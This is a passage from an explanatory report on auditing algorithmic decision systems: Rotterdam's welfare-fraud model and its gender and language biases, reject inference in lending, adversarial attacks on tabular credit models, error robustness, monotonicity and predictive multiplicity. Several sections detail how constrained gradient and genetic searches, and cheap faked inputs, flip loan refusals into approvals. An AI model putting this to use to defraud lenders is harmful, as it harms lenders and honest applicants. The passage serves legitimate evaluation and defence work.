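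van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that a critical reading of the model's categories could have exposed its biases before the city used it. They point to features about motherhood, past partners and language courses, and connect them with older ideas about who deserves welfare. Such a reading costs little and shows which features to question, but it can't show how much the model uses them. Whether a person was single had little effect on the score, for example, while the length of the current or last relationship made a clear difference.

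A standard importance ranking shows how much the trees use each feature. It can understate the importance of a group of related features, because the trees spread their use across the group. Rotterdam's model had about 20 features on language alone, covering how well people spoke, wrote and understood Dutch and how often they had met a caseworker about the language requirement. An evaluator should rank such features as a group as well as individually.

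She should then ask somebody at the agency what each value means. One feature stored a person's spoken language as a number. WIRED found that half the people in the data had the code "0", and the city didn't know what it stood for. People with this code were over-represented among people with high scores, while Dutch and Turkish speakers were under-represented. If "0" meant that nobody had filled in the field, the model was partly scoring people on how caseworkers kept their files.

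Caseworkers' comments had a similar problem. The system recorded any comment as 1 and an empty field as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. Lighthouse Reports found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that the lack of comments slightly raised the score of one test profile. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes. Of the 315 features, 54 came from caseworkers' judgements, including whether someone's clothes or make-up suited a job application.

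Some features remain objectionable even when the data are sound. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) reports the advice of an independent committee that reviewed Rotterdam's features one by one. The committee would allow missed appointments and reminders to send in documents, which clearly relate to the purpose of the check. It rejected gender, district, low literacy, number of children, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness, among others. It would also allow age, but that was no reason to trust what this model had learned about young people from 52 cases.

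### The attribute-swap test

A ranking of features doesn't show whom they push over the threshold. Comparing the scores of actual men and women doesn't settle this either, because the two groups also differ in age, language and much else. Lighthouse Reports therefore ran what can be called an attribute-swap test. For gender, it works as follows:

1. Fix the high-risk threshold. Lighthouse Reports used the score that separated the top 10% of the training data from the rest.
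2. Make two copies of the data set. Set everyone's gender to "woman" in one and to "man" in the other, and leave all other features alone.
3. Score both copies with the same model.
4. Count how many records in each copy exceed the threshold.

In the women's copy, about 113 people per thousand were above the threshold, compared with about 90 in the men's copy and a benchmark of 100 (10%). A record was therefore 1.25 times as likely to be above the threshold when it was listed as a woman's. Since the records were otherwise identical, gender caused the difference in the model's output.

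The journalists repeated the test with other features and with whole profiles:

| Values compared | How many times as likely to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | 1.25 |
| Dutch requirement not passed, compared with passed 720 days ago | More than 1.5 |
| Weak Dutch on all the language features, compared with strong Dutch | 2.22 |
| Mother with money problems and a past long relationship, compared with a man with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
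| Migrant mother, compared with a single Dutch man | More than 5 |

Giving every record in the data set the migrant-mother profile put more than 26% of them above the threshold. No single feature had as large an effect, so an evaluator who changes only one feature at a time would underestimate the effect on people with several of these characteristics.

WIRED changed an invented person's characteristics one at a time to show how each affected the risk ranking. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815 out of 30,000, with higher numbers meaning higher risk. Changing his gender to female added 4,542 places, having two children added another 2,134, the end of a long relationship 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. The resulting single mother ranked 28,717, above the high-risk cutoff of 27,000. The ranks are approximate because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the 30,000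 scores from the average and spread that the city supplied.

The swap can also give a very different result from a plain comparison. Actual parents were over-represented among high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but giving everybody one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things parents tended to have in common, such as a past relationship. An evaluator needs the swap to isolate the effect of the feature itself and the plain comparison to measure how heavily investigations would fall on the group. The swap alone is not enough, because a model without any feature for parenthood could pass it and still flag mainly parents for investigation.

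Anyone who repeats the test has to keep the altered records consistent. For example, a person whose "parent" field is true must have at least one child, so both fields have to change together. Lighthouse Reports found more than 130 such rules. Some altered records still described unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and the model's score for someone it will never be used to assess matters little. The journalists repeated their tests on artificial records designed to resemble the real ones and got mostly similar results. An evaluator can also remove the unlikely combinations and check whether the effect remains.

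A larger limitation was the lack of outcome labels. Lighthouse Reports could show that the model scored women higher, but could not check whether women had more violations or whether the model wrongly flagged them more often. The training data also differed from the city's population and had higher scores, so the threshold was uncertain. When the journalists instead used an estimate of the real threshold, nearly 50% of the records with the migrant-mother profile exceeded it.

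An evaluator inside the agency can fill the gap in the labels by using data on people investigated at random. Among those whose payments were correct, she can compare how often the model would have flagged each group. If the rates were 16% for people with weak Dutch and 8% for the others, innocent people with weak Dutch would face twice the risk of an investigation, even if their group had more violations overall.

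She should ask to see the dated results of such tests as well as the code. Rotterdam's code included a check for over-represented groups, but the city never ran it. Officials told WIRED that they had run similar tests, which did find over-represented groups. The city removed some features and kept using the model until late 2021.

### Whether the model beats random selection by enough to matter

According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam's internal documents described the model as 50% more accurate than random selection, but Lighthouse does not name the measure. If the figure refers to the hit rate and the comparison is with the city's random sample, which had a hit rate of 21%, the model's hit rate was about 31.5% (1.5 × 21%). In 1,000 investigations, the city would find about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

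The city may instead have measured the gain on held-out training cases, half of which were violations. The hit rate on those cases would be 75%. With the same catch rate and false positive rate, it would fall to about 44% where only 21% of cases were violations, so most of the people flagged would have had correct payments.

The city also shared a ROC curve, which plots the share of violations caught against the share of correct cases flagged at every threshold. Random selection gives a diagonal line. With a hit rate of 31.5%, a model that flags the top 10% catches 15% of the violations and flags 8.7% of the correct cases, which is close to the diagonal. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the curve for Lighthouse Reports, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% gain is real, but it is fair to warn that the model was poor at distinguishing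 violations from correct cases.

In 1,000 investigations, even a weak model would find about 105 more violations than random selection, and so spare about 105 people with correct payments. Reducing needless investigations is one of the aims listed in the city's privacy assessment. But random selection gives each of the 30,000 recipients the same one-in-thirty chance of being investigated each year, while the model concentrates investigations on people with certain characteristics and may select some of them year after year. Random selection also produces the unbiased labels that the next model needs. These advantages seem a lot to give up for 105 more violations per 1,000 investigations, particularly if many of the violations are small mistakes.

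Random selection is also the easiest baseline to beat, so the evaluator should compare the model with the method caseworkers used before and with a simple rule, such as checking people who have ignored two reminders. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's court of audit, found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms performed better than older methods.

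The comparison needs more random cases than an agency may expect. If 1,000 people were investigated at random, about 100 would fall in the top tenth of the model's scores. If 31 of them had a violation, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate would run from about 22% to 40%, and its low end would be barely above the base rate of 21%. With 5,000 random cases and the same hit rate, the interval would run from about 27% to 35%, which is enough to show that the model has some value.

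### When only accepted borrowers have labels

A welfare agency can investigate anyone on its books, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose it accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 30 of them default. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate for all applicants is 3%. If all of them would have, it is 43%. The lender's repayment records are the same in both cases. (Police records have a related gap, because they leave out crimes that nobody reported or noticed.)

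The missing labels can reverse the meaning of a feature. For example, if 100 people apply without a payslip, a loan officer might accept only the ten she knows have steady work. If all ten repay, a model trained on the accepted loans may learn that a missing payslip predicts repayment, and approve the other 90.

Lenders call the attempt to fill this gap "reject inference". Every method depends on an assumption that the evaluator should ask the lender to defend:

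| Method | What the lender does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to accepted borrowers who resemble refused applicants | Accepted and refused people with the same recorded features would repay equally often, and every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance |
| Extrapolation | Predicts outcomes for refused applicants and trains on the predictions | The pattern among accepted borrowers continues below the threshold |
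| Assumed higher risk | Supposes that refused applicants default, say, twice as often as predicted | The multiplier is right |
| Selection model, such as Heckman's | Estimates acceptance and repayment together | Something affected acceptance but not repayment, and the unrecorded influences follow the assumed distribution |
| Outside records | Checks how refused applicants repaid other lenders | They would have repaid this loan similarly, and those who found another loan resemble those who didn't |
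| Random acceptance | Lends to a random sample of people it would normally refuse | The sample is large enough, and the lender treats these loans like any others |

Reweighting would fail in the payslip example because it can't allow for what the officer knew but didn't record. The lender accepted one in ten of these applicants, so each accepted applicant would count ten times, and the estimate would be that all 100 would have repaid. Reweighting also fails if the lender refused everyone below a fixed score, because there are then no accepted applicants below that score to reweight. Extrapolation still gives an estimate there, but the lender has no repayment data to check it against.

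If a lender assigns files to loan officers at random, it can compare strict and lenient officers to estimate how some rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose a strict officer accepts 50 of 100 applicants and 2 of those borrowers default, while a lenient officer accepts 70 of another 100 and 8 default. If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, the 20 additional borrowers account for about 6 defaults, a rate of about 30%. The lender can't use this comparison to estimate the default rate among the 30 applicants whom both officers would refuse.

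Random acceptance needs the weakest assumptions but costs money. If a lender makes 100 test loans of 500 euros and 30 borrowers repay nothing, it loses 15,000 euros, less the interest from the other 70. The borrowers who default may suffer too, so the loans should be small and the lender shouldn't offer them to people who clearly can't afford to repay. If the lender hasn't made such loans and has no other credible evidence about refused applicants, the evaluator should trust the lender's accuracy figure only for the kind of people it already accepts.

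## Testing whether small changes to a record flip the decision

Even accuracy measured on randomly chosen cases covers only the records people submitted. The evaluator should next alter some of these records and see which decisions change. She needs her table of who can change which feature and a way to score records with the model.

An invented loan application shows how the test works. The applicant earns 2,400 euros a month, has held her job for 14 months and pays 400 euros a month on other debts. She asks for 7,200 euros over 36 months, or 200 euros a month ignoring interest. Debt payments would take 25% of her income (600 out of 2,400). The lender's scorecard starts at 584, adds 2 points for every 100 euros of monthly income and 1 point for every month in the job, and subtracts 2 points for every percentage point of the debt ratio. She scores 584 + 48 + 14 − 50 = 596. The lender approves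 scores of 600 or more, so it refuses her. Suppose the refusal is correct because she would not repay.

1. Fix the features that she can't change, such as her date of birth and the credit bureau's record of missed payments.
2. Write down the domain constraints. Here the instalment equals the amount divided by the term, the debt ratio equals all debt payments divided by income, and the term must be 12, 24, 36, 48 or 60 months.
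3. Set a budget, which is the largest total change the attacker may make.
4. Search for the smallest valid change within the budget that flips the decision.
5. Repeat this for a large sample of records, and report robust accuracy (the share of cases the model still gets right after the attack) beside ordinary accuracy.

For this applicant, an income of 2,500 euros is enough to flip the decision. It adds 2 points directly and lowers the debt ratio to 24%, which adds another 2. Four more months in the job would also be enough. Spreading the loan over 48 months would flip the decision too, but that isn't a fault in the model, because a longer term lowers her monthly burden. The evaluator should count a flip as a fault only if the change leaves the correct decision the same. Other flips can still help explain decisions. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) uses a similar search to explain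 a credit scorecard's decisions, and a refused applicant would probably like to know about the 48-month option.

A search that ignores the constraints can miss real flips and report impossible ones. If it raises the income but leaves the debt ratio at 25%, it needs 2,600 euros to reach 600 points, twice the increase a real applicant would need. If it changes only the debt ratio, it finds a flip at 23%, but no applicant could submit that record, because 600 euros is 25% of 2,400. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, 2023) makes the related point that in card-fraud detection, where a model computes many features from a few raw fields, an attacker changes the raw fields and the test has to carry each change through to the computed ones.

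### How the Constrained Adaptive Attack searches

An evaluator can search by hand for small changes that flip the decision if a record has only a few fields, but needs software if it has dozens. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines two kinds of search that both respect four types of constraint: features that stay fixed, upper and lower bounds, the type of each value (a whole number or a category, for example), and relationships between features.

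The first is a gradient search. The gradient measures how fast the model's error grows as each feature changes. The software moves all the changeable features at once in the direction that increases the error minus a penalty for every constraint the new record breaks. It then recalculates any field that a formula determines, such as the debt ratio, and brings the record back within the budget if it has gone over. It does this ten times and halves the size of its steps when progress stalls. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, to reduce the risk of getting stuck among invalid records.

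If the gradient search fails, a genetic search runs next. It makes a population of altered copies and rates each one by how close the model comes to the wrong answer, how far the copy is from the original, and how badly it breaks the constraints. It keeps the best copies and swaps values between them to make the next generation, repeating this for 100 generations. The genetic search is slower but needs no gradient, so it also works on decision trees, whose scores stay flat until a value crosses a cut-off and then jump.

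The gradient search and the genetic search each find flips that the other misses. Across four data sets, only the gradient search succeeded on 477 records, and only the genetic search succeeded on 953. Running the faster gradient search first also saves time. On one loan model, the combination took 10 seconds, while the genetic search by itself took 50.

A weak attack makes a weak model look safe. An older gradient attack that Simonetto and colleagues tried on a loan model called TabTransformer left its accuracy unchanged at 69.5%, while the combined attack cut it to 7.9%. Stopping an attack too early can mislead in the same way. A model for detecting hijacked computers was still 94% accurate after 100 generations of genetic search, but its accuracy fell below 40% after 200 and to zero after 1,000. An evaluator should keep increasing the effort until accuracy stops falling, and even then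 treat the result as an upper limit on the model's accuracy under attack. Mathematical proofs of robustness would remove this uncertainty, but *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that they often scale poorly to tables with many features and varied constraints.

### What the attack did to loan models

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used the attack to build TabularBench, a public comparison of more than 200 models. Its credit data cover 1.2 million loans from LendingClub, an American online lender. Borrowers did not repay a fifth of these loans. The researchers treated 19 features under LendingClub's control as fixed.

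They attacked only bad loans that the model had correctly marked for refusal. "Accuracy" here therefore means the share of bad loans that the model would refuse. Out of 1,000 bad loans, TabTransformer would refuse 695. The attack turns 616 of these into approvals, which leaves 79, or 7.9%. The table gives the results for five neural networks designed for tabular data, in per cent:

| Model | Standard training, ordinary accuracy | Standard training, robust accuracy | Adversarial training, ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
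|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |

With standard training, the five models are within about three points of each other on ordinary accuracy, and a lender choosing by accuracy alone would pick TabTransformer over STG. Under attack, STG still rejects more than half of the bad loans, while the other four models reject almost none.

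Accuracy on a normal test set hides this difference because the set contains only the usual combinations of features. Suppose an applicant's stated job title and her payment history at the credit bureau predict default equally well and nearly always agree. A model that relies on the title and one that relies on the payment history will refuse almost the same people. If an applicant invents a better title, only the first model's decision changes. STG learns during training to switch off features it doesn't need. This may leave an attacker fewer features to manipulate, but the experiments don't establish that this explains the difference.

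Simonetto and colleagues also found in the benchmark that, for models with standard training, there was no relation between how well a model resisted an attack that ignored the constraints and how well it resisted one that obeyed them. A lender that used the simpler attack, which ignores the constraints, to choose between these models could easily pick one that is weak against the other.

LendingClub had approved every loan in the data, so these figures don't cover the applicants it rejected. A model that refused everybody would score 100% in both columns, so an evaluator should also check how many good borrowers the model refuses.

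### Adversarial training

The last two columns of the table show the usual defence, which is to attack the model while training it. For each batch of training records, the software searches for the change that hurts the model most, keeps the original label and trains the model on the altered records. It repeats this as the model changes. In symbols, training looks for the model weights θ that minimise the average over all records of

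max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y),

where x is the record, δ the change, y the true outcome and L the penalty for a wrong answer.

Adversarial training worked very well for TabTransformer and RLN, without reducing their ordinary accuracy. VIME gained only 8 points. STG, previously the most robust model, now refused only 15.6% of bad loans even without an attack, and TabNet refused none. A plausible explanation is that TabNet could no longer tell altered bad loans from good ones, so it reduced its error by approving everyone, since four loans in five are good. A supplier's statement that it used adversarial training is therefore no evidence of robustness unless it also reports the model's accuracy after that training, both with and without an attack.

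*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) tested logistic regression, a simple neural network and a transformer on loans from a peer-to-peer lender, using several kinds of attack. Adversarial training was most effective as a defence when the test attack was of the same kind as the training attack. An evaluator should therefore use at least one attack that the developers didn't train on.

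A less obvious difficulty is that the altered record keeps its original label. If the software raises the applicant's income from 2,400 to 2,500 euros and keeps the label "defaulted", it treats the extra 100 euros as false. With many such records, the model learns to give income less weight, and someone who really earns 2,500 may lose a loan. This may be acceptable for a figure that anyone can type in, but not for one the lender takes directly from tax data. Developers should let the training attack change only the features that people can fake.

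### Tree-based and pre-trained models

Most lenders don't use the neural networks in TabularBench. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient-boosted trees, the kind of model Rotterdam used, remain the standard choice for a highly accurate scorecard, and that logistic regression is still an important reference for regulators. Boosted trees are also vulnerable, and *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) traces the first systematic demonstrations to 2016.

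Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative. Developers train them in advance on huge numbers of tables, mostly artificial ones. The lender then supplies several thousand past loans with their outcomes as examples, and the model predicts the outcome of a new application without any further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two of them, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, along with XGBoost (a popular program for boosted trees) and a random forest, which averages the answers of many separate trees. They used the same LendingClub data and again counted only bad loans. The last column gives the accuracy on altered records that the researchers had made to fool a different model, VIME:

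| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Direct attack | Records made to fool VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 10.2 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 6.5 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| STG | 66.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 |

The random forest's nearly threefold advantage over XGBoost on the direct attack overstates its robustness, as the last column shows. Only the genetic search works on trees, and it evidently missed many flips that a gradient search on VIME found. Anyone evaluating a tree-based model should therefore also train a neural network on the same data, attack it, and test the resulting records on the trees.

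On unaltered records, TabPFNv2 would have refused 60% of the bad loans, but only 34% of the loans it refused were bad, so about two-thirds of the borrowers it turned down had repaid their loans.

Djilani and colleagues also tried to strengthen the foundation models. Adjusting the models' weights helped little. Replacing some of the example loans with attacked copies worked better, raising robust accuracy to 41.2% for TabPFNv2 and 39.6% for TabICL while barely changing ordinary accuracy. Both remained far below the 70% robust accuracy of an adversarially trained TabTransformer.

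In the comparison by Baesens and colleagues, the newer TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results of 33 methods for predicting default, ahead of boosted trees. The attack results are for their predecessors, and a lender can't assume that they carry over. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that models with nearly the same accuracy reach their answers in different ways and fail under different changes. TabPFNv2 behaves as if the most similar example rows voted on the answer, so someone who flips the labels of a few influential rows can corrupt its predictions. TabICLv2 compares each new record with an average member of each class, and stretching the distances between values disrupts its predictions even when the order of the values stays the same. A lender that uses such a model has to protect the table of example loans as well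 as test the applications.

### How realistic the attack is

TabularBench reports what a very capable attacker could do. A lender may reasonably object that its applicants are less capable, and the evaluator can address most of the reasons for this objection by changing the test.

The budget in these experiments limits how far a record can move, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each feature. The limit was 0.5. If a lender rescales monthly incomes from 0 to 10,000 euros so that they run from 0 to 1, this budget allows income alone to change by 5,000 euros a month, which is a large change. A smaller budget may not protect the model, however. When Djilani and colleagues halved it, the two foundation models did little better on the loan data.

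The distance also poorly reflects how hard each change is to fake. On that income scale, raising the applicant's income from 2,400 to 2,500 euros has a distance of about 0.014. With time in the job scaled from 0 to 60 months, adding four months has a distance of 0.067, nearly five times as much. But faking the higher income may require a forged payslip that costs 50 euros, while faking the extra months may require only a friend who answers the phone as her employer.

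*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) therefore measures changes by their cost instead of by distance. The attacker can make any valid change that fits within a fixed budget of money. Costs, unlike distances, can apply to categories and can depend on direction, so that raising a figure costs more than lowering it. In a second version, the budget is the attacker's gain minus the profit she wants, so an applicant for a large loan can afford changes that would not be worthwhile for a small one. In the experiments, a defence that assumed the same budget for everybody could weaken protection against attackers who target the most valuable cases, while a defence designed around profit worked against both fixed-budget and profit-seeking attackers.

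Kireev and colleagues point out that the costs in the evaluator's table can be rough, as long as they are not too high. If a forged payslip costs between 30 and 80 euros, she should use 30. She can then report robust accuracy at budgets of, say, 0, 20, 50 and 200 euros, which a manager will understand more easily than a distance of 0.5.

Attackers may not need to know the model they want to fool. Records altered to fool VIME worked on XGBoost as well as a direct attack did. But VIME had been trained on the same million loan records, which few applicants would have, and the attack weakens when the attacker has less information. When the attacker's copy of TabPFNv2 used the same example loans as the target, the target's robust accuracy was 9%. It was about 33% when the copy used different loans from the same source, and 46% when it used only a tenth of the true examples. A broker can make up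 much of the difference with years of past applications, as can anyone using a website that quotes a decision for any figures entered. The evaluator should run the test twice, once with full access and once with only as many trial scores as an outsider could obtain.

Staff can catch an odd record only if they see it in time. In *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) studied a working system at the bank BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg. A random forest of 500 trees decides whether customers may overdraw their accounts, and it had handled over 400,000 requests in 30 months. An employee reviews any request it rejects, but if it approves one, the bank checks only later whether the customer repaid. An attacker wants an approval, so no employee would see the altered record in time.

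The customer can't influence 30 of the 46 features in the study's model. A standard attack on decision trees changed the outcome in 75% of cases, but every altered record broke a constraint, so its real success rate was zero. Ghamizi and colleagues then wrote a genetic search that obeyed the constraints and also tried to maximise the overdraft amount. It found valid attacks for 8.45% of the real overdrafts. This is far less than the 90% or so that the loan models in TabularBench lost, though the models, data and attacks all differ. After retraining on the altered records, the system withstood the same attack. A new attack aimed at the retrained system would have been a harder test.

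The bank could have software look for odd records instead. Itzhakev and colleagues compare each record with others that received the same decision, because a record can look ordinary among all applicants but unusual among approved ones. For example, an approved applicant with a long job history but no bureau record might stand out. Nobody has established which measure of oddness matches what a loan officer would notice. Simonetto and colleagues found that researchers had not checked the measures against human judgement or compared them with each other.

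### Typing errors, rounding and late updates

Most wrong entries have no attacker behind them, so the evaluator should also make the changes that clerks, forms and slow databases make. Here is the applicant's record again, with the debt ratio recalculated each time:

| What happened | Value the model receives | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Income 2,400 | 596 | Refused |
| Clerk swapped the first two digits | Income 4,200 | 653 | Approved |
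| Clerk swapped the middle digits | Income 2,040 | 580 | Refused |
| Form rounded income to the nearest 500 | Income 2,500 | 600 | Approved |
| Form rounded job length down to whole years | 12 months | 594 | Refused |
| Bureau removed a 50-euro monthly debt that she had paid off | Other debts 350 | 600.2 | Approved |

The last row shows the effect of a late update. If she had paid off the debt three weeks earlier but the bureau had not yet recorded the payment, the lender would refuse her, although its own rule would have accepted her on an up-to-date record.

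The same test applies to benefits. If the cleaner's landlord was just slow to record a change of rent, correcting the entry would lower her risk score from 0.27 to 0.14, below the threshold of 0.25, and the agency would not flag her.

Testing a single record can show that an error flips the decision, but not how often this happens. To estimate that, the evaluator needs the rate of each error, which she can take from the log of corrections or measure by having a second clerk re-enter 500 forms. If 1% of 10,000 applications contain swapped digits in the income field, and this flips the decision in a fifth of them, 20 decisions will be wrong. If the form also rounds half of all incomes, and this flips the decision in only 1% of those cases, another 50 will be wrong. Rounding causes more wrong decisions even though it is less likely to flip any one of them, and the lender can remove it by redesigning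 the form.

Some flips are unavoidable, because any threshold separates people who are almost alike. Large jumps from a single error, such as the 57 points from the swapped digits, are the ones to worry about. A lender can catch many of these by comparing the entry with the payslip before it scores the application. The evaluator should also count flips by group. Someone with three part-time employers has more figures for a clerk to mistype and more updates that can arrive late, so a model that is equally sensitive to small errors for everyone may still make more mistakes about her.

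Passing this test is weak evidence that a model can withstand deliberate attacks, and the reverse may also be true. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* included a crude random corruption called salt-and-pepper noise. Training on it made the models only slightly more robust, and less of the benefit carried over to other kinds of attack.

### Monotonicity checks

Some changes should move the score in only one direction. For example, a higher income, all else equal, should not lower an applicant's chance of a loan. To test this, the evaluator takes a sample of records, raises the income in small steps, recalculates the fields that depend on it, and checks whether the score falls at any step.

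The applicant's scorecard passes, since more income always adds points and always reduces the debt ratio. (It is also easy to manipulate, so the check is no substitute for the attack.) Suppose the lender replaces it with boosted trees, which give her these scores:

| Monthly income | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 596 | Refused |
| 2,500 | 603 | Approved |
| 2,600 | 597 | Refused |
| 2,700 | 604 | Approved |

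Someone in her position who earns 2,600 euros could get the loan by hiding 100 euros of income. The dip may come from a few defaults among the training cases with incomes near 2,600. The dip would hardly affect the accuracy figure, but the lender could not defend it to a refused applicant.

Before seeing any results, the evaluator should write down which way she expects each change to move the score, because it is easy to invent a reason for a strange pattern afterwards. For a loan, neither more missed payments nor a missing payslip should raise the score. A model trained only on accepted loans can wrongly learn that a missing payslip is a good sign, and the payslip check would expose this error. Many features, such as age or the purpose of the loan, have no obvious direction, and she should leave them out of the test.

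In welfare, the check can show that a model penalizes honest reporting. The cleaner's total rose by 1.2 because her income had changed. A claimant who conceals the same change avoids those points and gets a lower risk score. The agency may have found that income changes often lead to overpayments, but it should at least make sure that reporting a change on time never results in a higher risk score than reporting it late.

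Developers can build the expected directions into a model. For example, XGBoost has a setting that prevents the score from falling as a chosen feature rises. In the loan example, developers would have to set directions for both income and the debt ratio, because a higher income changes both. The evaluator can then compare accuracy with and without the setting. If the difference is small, the lender has little reason to keep a model whose score sometimes falls when income rises.

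## Testing whether an equally accurate model would decide differently

A lender that trains its model with and without such a setting may get two versions that are about equally accurate but refuse different people. This disagreement between similarly accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives a small example in which 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Each of four models gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and for each person, one model decides differently from the other three.

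Suppose an applicant scores 598, two points below the lender's threshold. If the developers had trained the model on a slightly different sample of past loans, she might have scored 601. The choice of sample has nothing to do with whether she will repay, so a refusal that depends on it is an adversarial outcome, although nobody attacked the model. The lender can't defend the refusal by citing the model's accuracy, because the version that would have approved her is just as accurate.

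The reasons the lender gives her are also unstable. Marx and colleagues point out that competing models can produce contradictory explanations of the same refusal. *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a 2025 survey, adds that advice on how to get accepted may stop working when the lender updates the model, so she could follow it for a year and still be refused.

### Retraining the model and counting agreement

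In the previous test the evaluator changed the record and kept the model fixed. Here she keeps the record fixed and changes the model:

1. Set aside a test sample of people, chosen at random if possible, and keep them out of all training.
2. From the remaining n cases, draw n at random with replacement. Some cases will appear more than once, and about 37% won't appear at all.
3. Repeat the developers' whole procedure on this sample, including the choice of threshold. Keep the new version if its accuracy is within, say, one percentage point of the original's.
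4. Do this many times, and score everyone in the test sample with every version.
5. For each person, compute how often two versions drawn at random agree.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, call the result of the last step self-consistency. If a versions approve someone and r versions reject her, with B versions in total, then

agreement = 1 − 2·a·r / (B·(B − 1)).

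Suppose 6 of 10 versions approve the applicant and 4 reject her. Ten versions make 45 pairs. The approving versions form 15 pairs that agree and the rejecting versions form 6, so two versions drawn at random agree in 21 of 45 pairs, or 47%. Other splits give these values:

| Split among 10 versions | Pairs that agree | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | 45 | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 36 | 80% |
| 8 to 2 | 29 | 64% |
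| 7 to 3 | 24 | 53% |
| 6 to 4 | 21 | 47% |
| 5 to 5 | 20 | 44% |

A figure of 47% indicates low agreement, because the lowest possible value with ten versions is 44%. The minimum rises to about 50% with very many versions, so the evaluator should compare only figures based on the same number of versions. Ten versions are enough to explain the calculation but too few for a real test, for which Cooper and colleagues used 101.

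The test needs only the training data and the developers' code. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) think it may even be feasible during an audit. The evaluator should report the share of people at each level of agreement between the models, overall and by group, because an average would hide the people on whom the models split almost evenly.

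A decision can be wrong even when most versions of the model agree on it, because they can all learn the same false pattern from biased labels. This would happen in the earlier example of women investigated only after tips.

### How much equally accurate models disagree

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on COMPAS, a set of American defendants' records used to predict re-arrest. For about half the people in the test sample, pairs of models gave the same prediction less than 70% of the time. For nearly a quarter, the figure was about 50%, the same as for coin tosses. On Old Adult, a set of American census records used to predict income, the figure was above 90% for most people, but decisions about men were less stable than decisions about women.

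They also found that the gap in error rates between groups varied greatly from one version to the next, and that most of it disappeared when they averaged over many versions. A bias test on a single trained model may therefore partly reflect which examples happened to be in the training sample. The gap still affects the people scored by that model, but the evaluator should repeat the test on the retrained versions before concluding that the data or the features caused it.

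Retraining finds only some of the competing models, so it can show that a problem exists, but a good result doesn't rule one out. Marx and colleagues searched more thoroughly. For each person, their software looked for the most accurate linear model that would reverse the decision about them. If that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's, they counted the decision as dependent on the choice of model. This was true of 44% of the people in the COMPAS data, and switching to a single competing model could change 17% of the decisions. When they instead fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings, they found that only 10% of people had decisions that depended on the choice of model, and that a single switch could change only 7% of decisions.

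Across eight data sets on re-arrest and missed court dates, the thorough search found that the decision depended on the choice of model for between 4% and 53% of people. This share sometimes differed widely between groups. In the data on violent re-arrest, it was 72.9% for African-Americans and 37.2% for white people.

A model's accuracy limits how often it can disagree with its competitors, because two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If the lender's model is wrong for 10% of people and a competitor is wrong for 11%, they can disagree on at most 21% of people. The COMPAS model was wrong about a third of the time, so a similarly accurate competitor could disagree with it on up to 66% of people.

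Newer work shows that the problem can be milder. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether prisoners will return after release. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Agreement averaged 91%, and all 78 models gave the same result for nearly 70% of the people. Most of the disputed cases lay close to the threshold. The models mostly agreed even though they weighted the same features quite differently, which shows that different scoring rules do not always produce different decisions.

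All 78 models had to satisfy monotonicity constraints and keep error rates similar across groups. Singh and Castillo suggest that these requirements may have excluded some models that would have disagreed. If so, the monotonicity constraints may also make a lender's decisions less arbitrary, though the study did not test their effect separately.

### Picking the version that gives the desired answer

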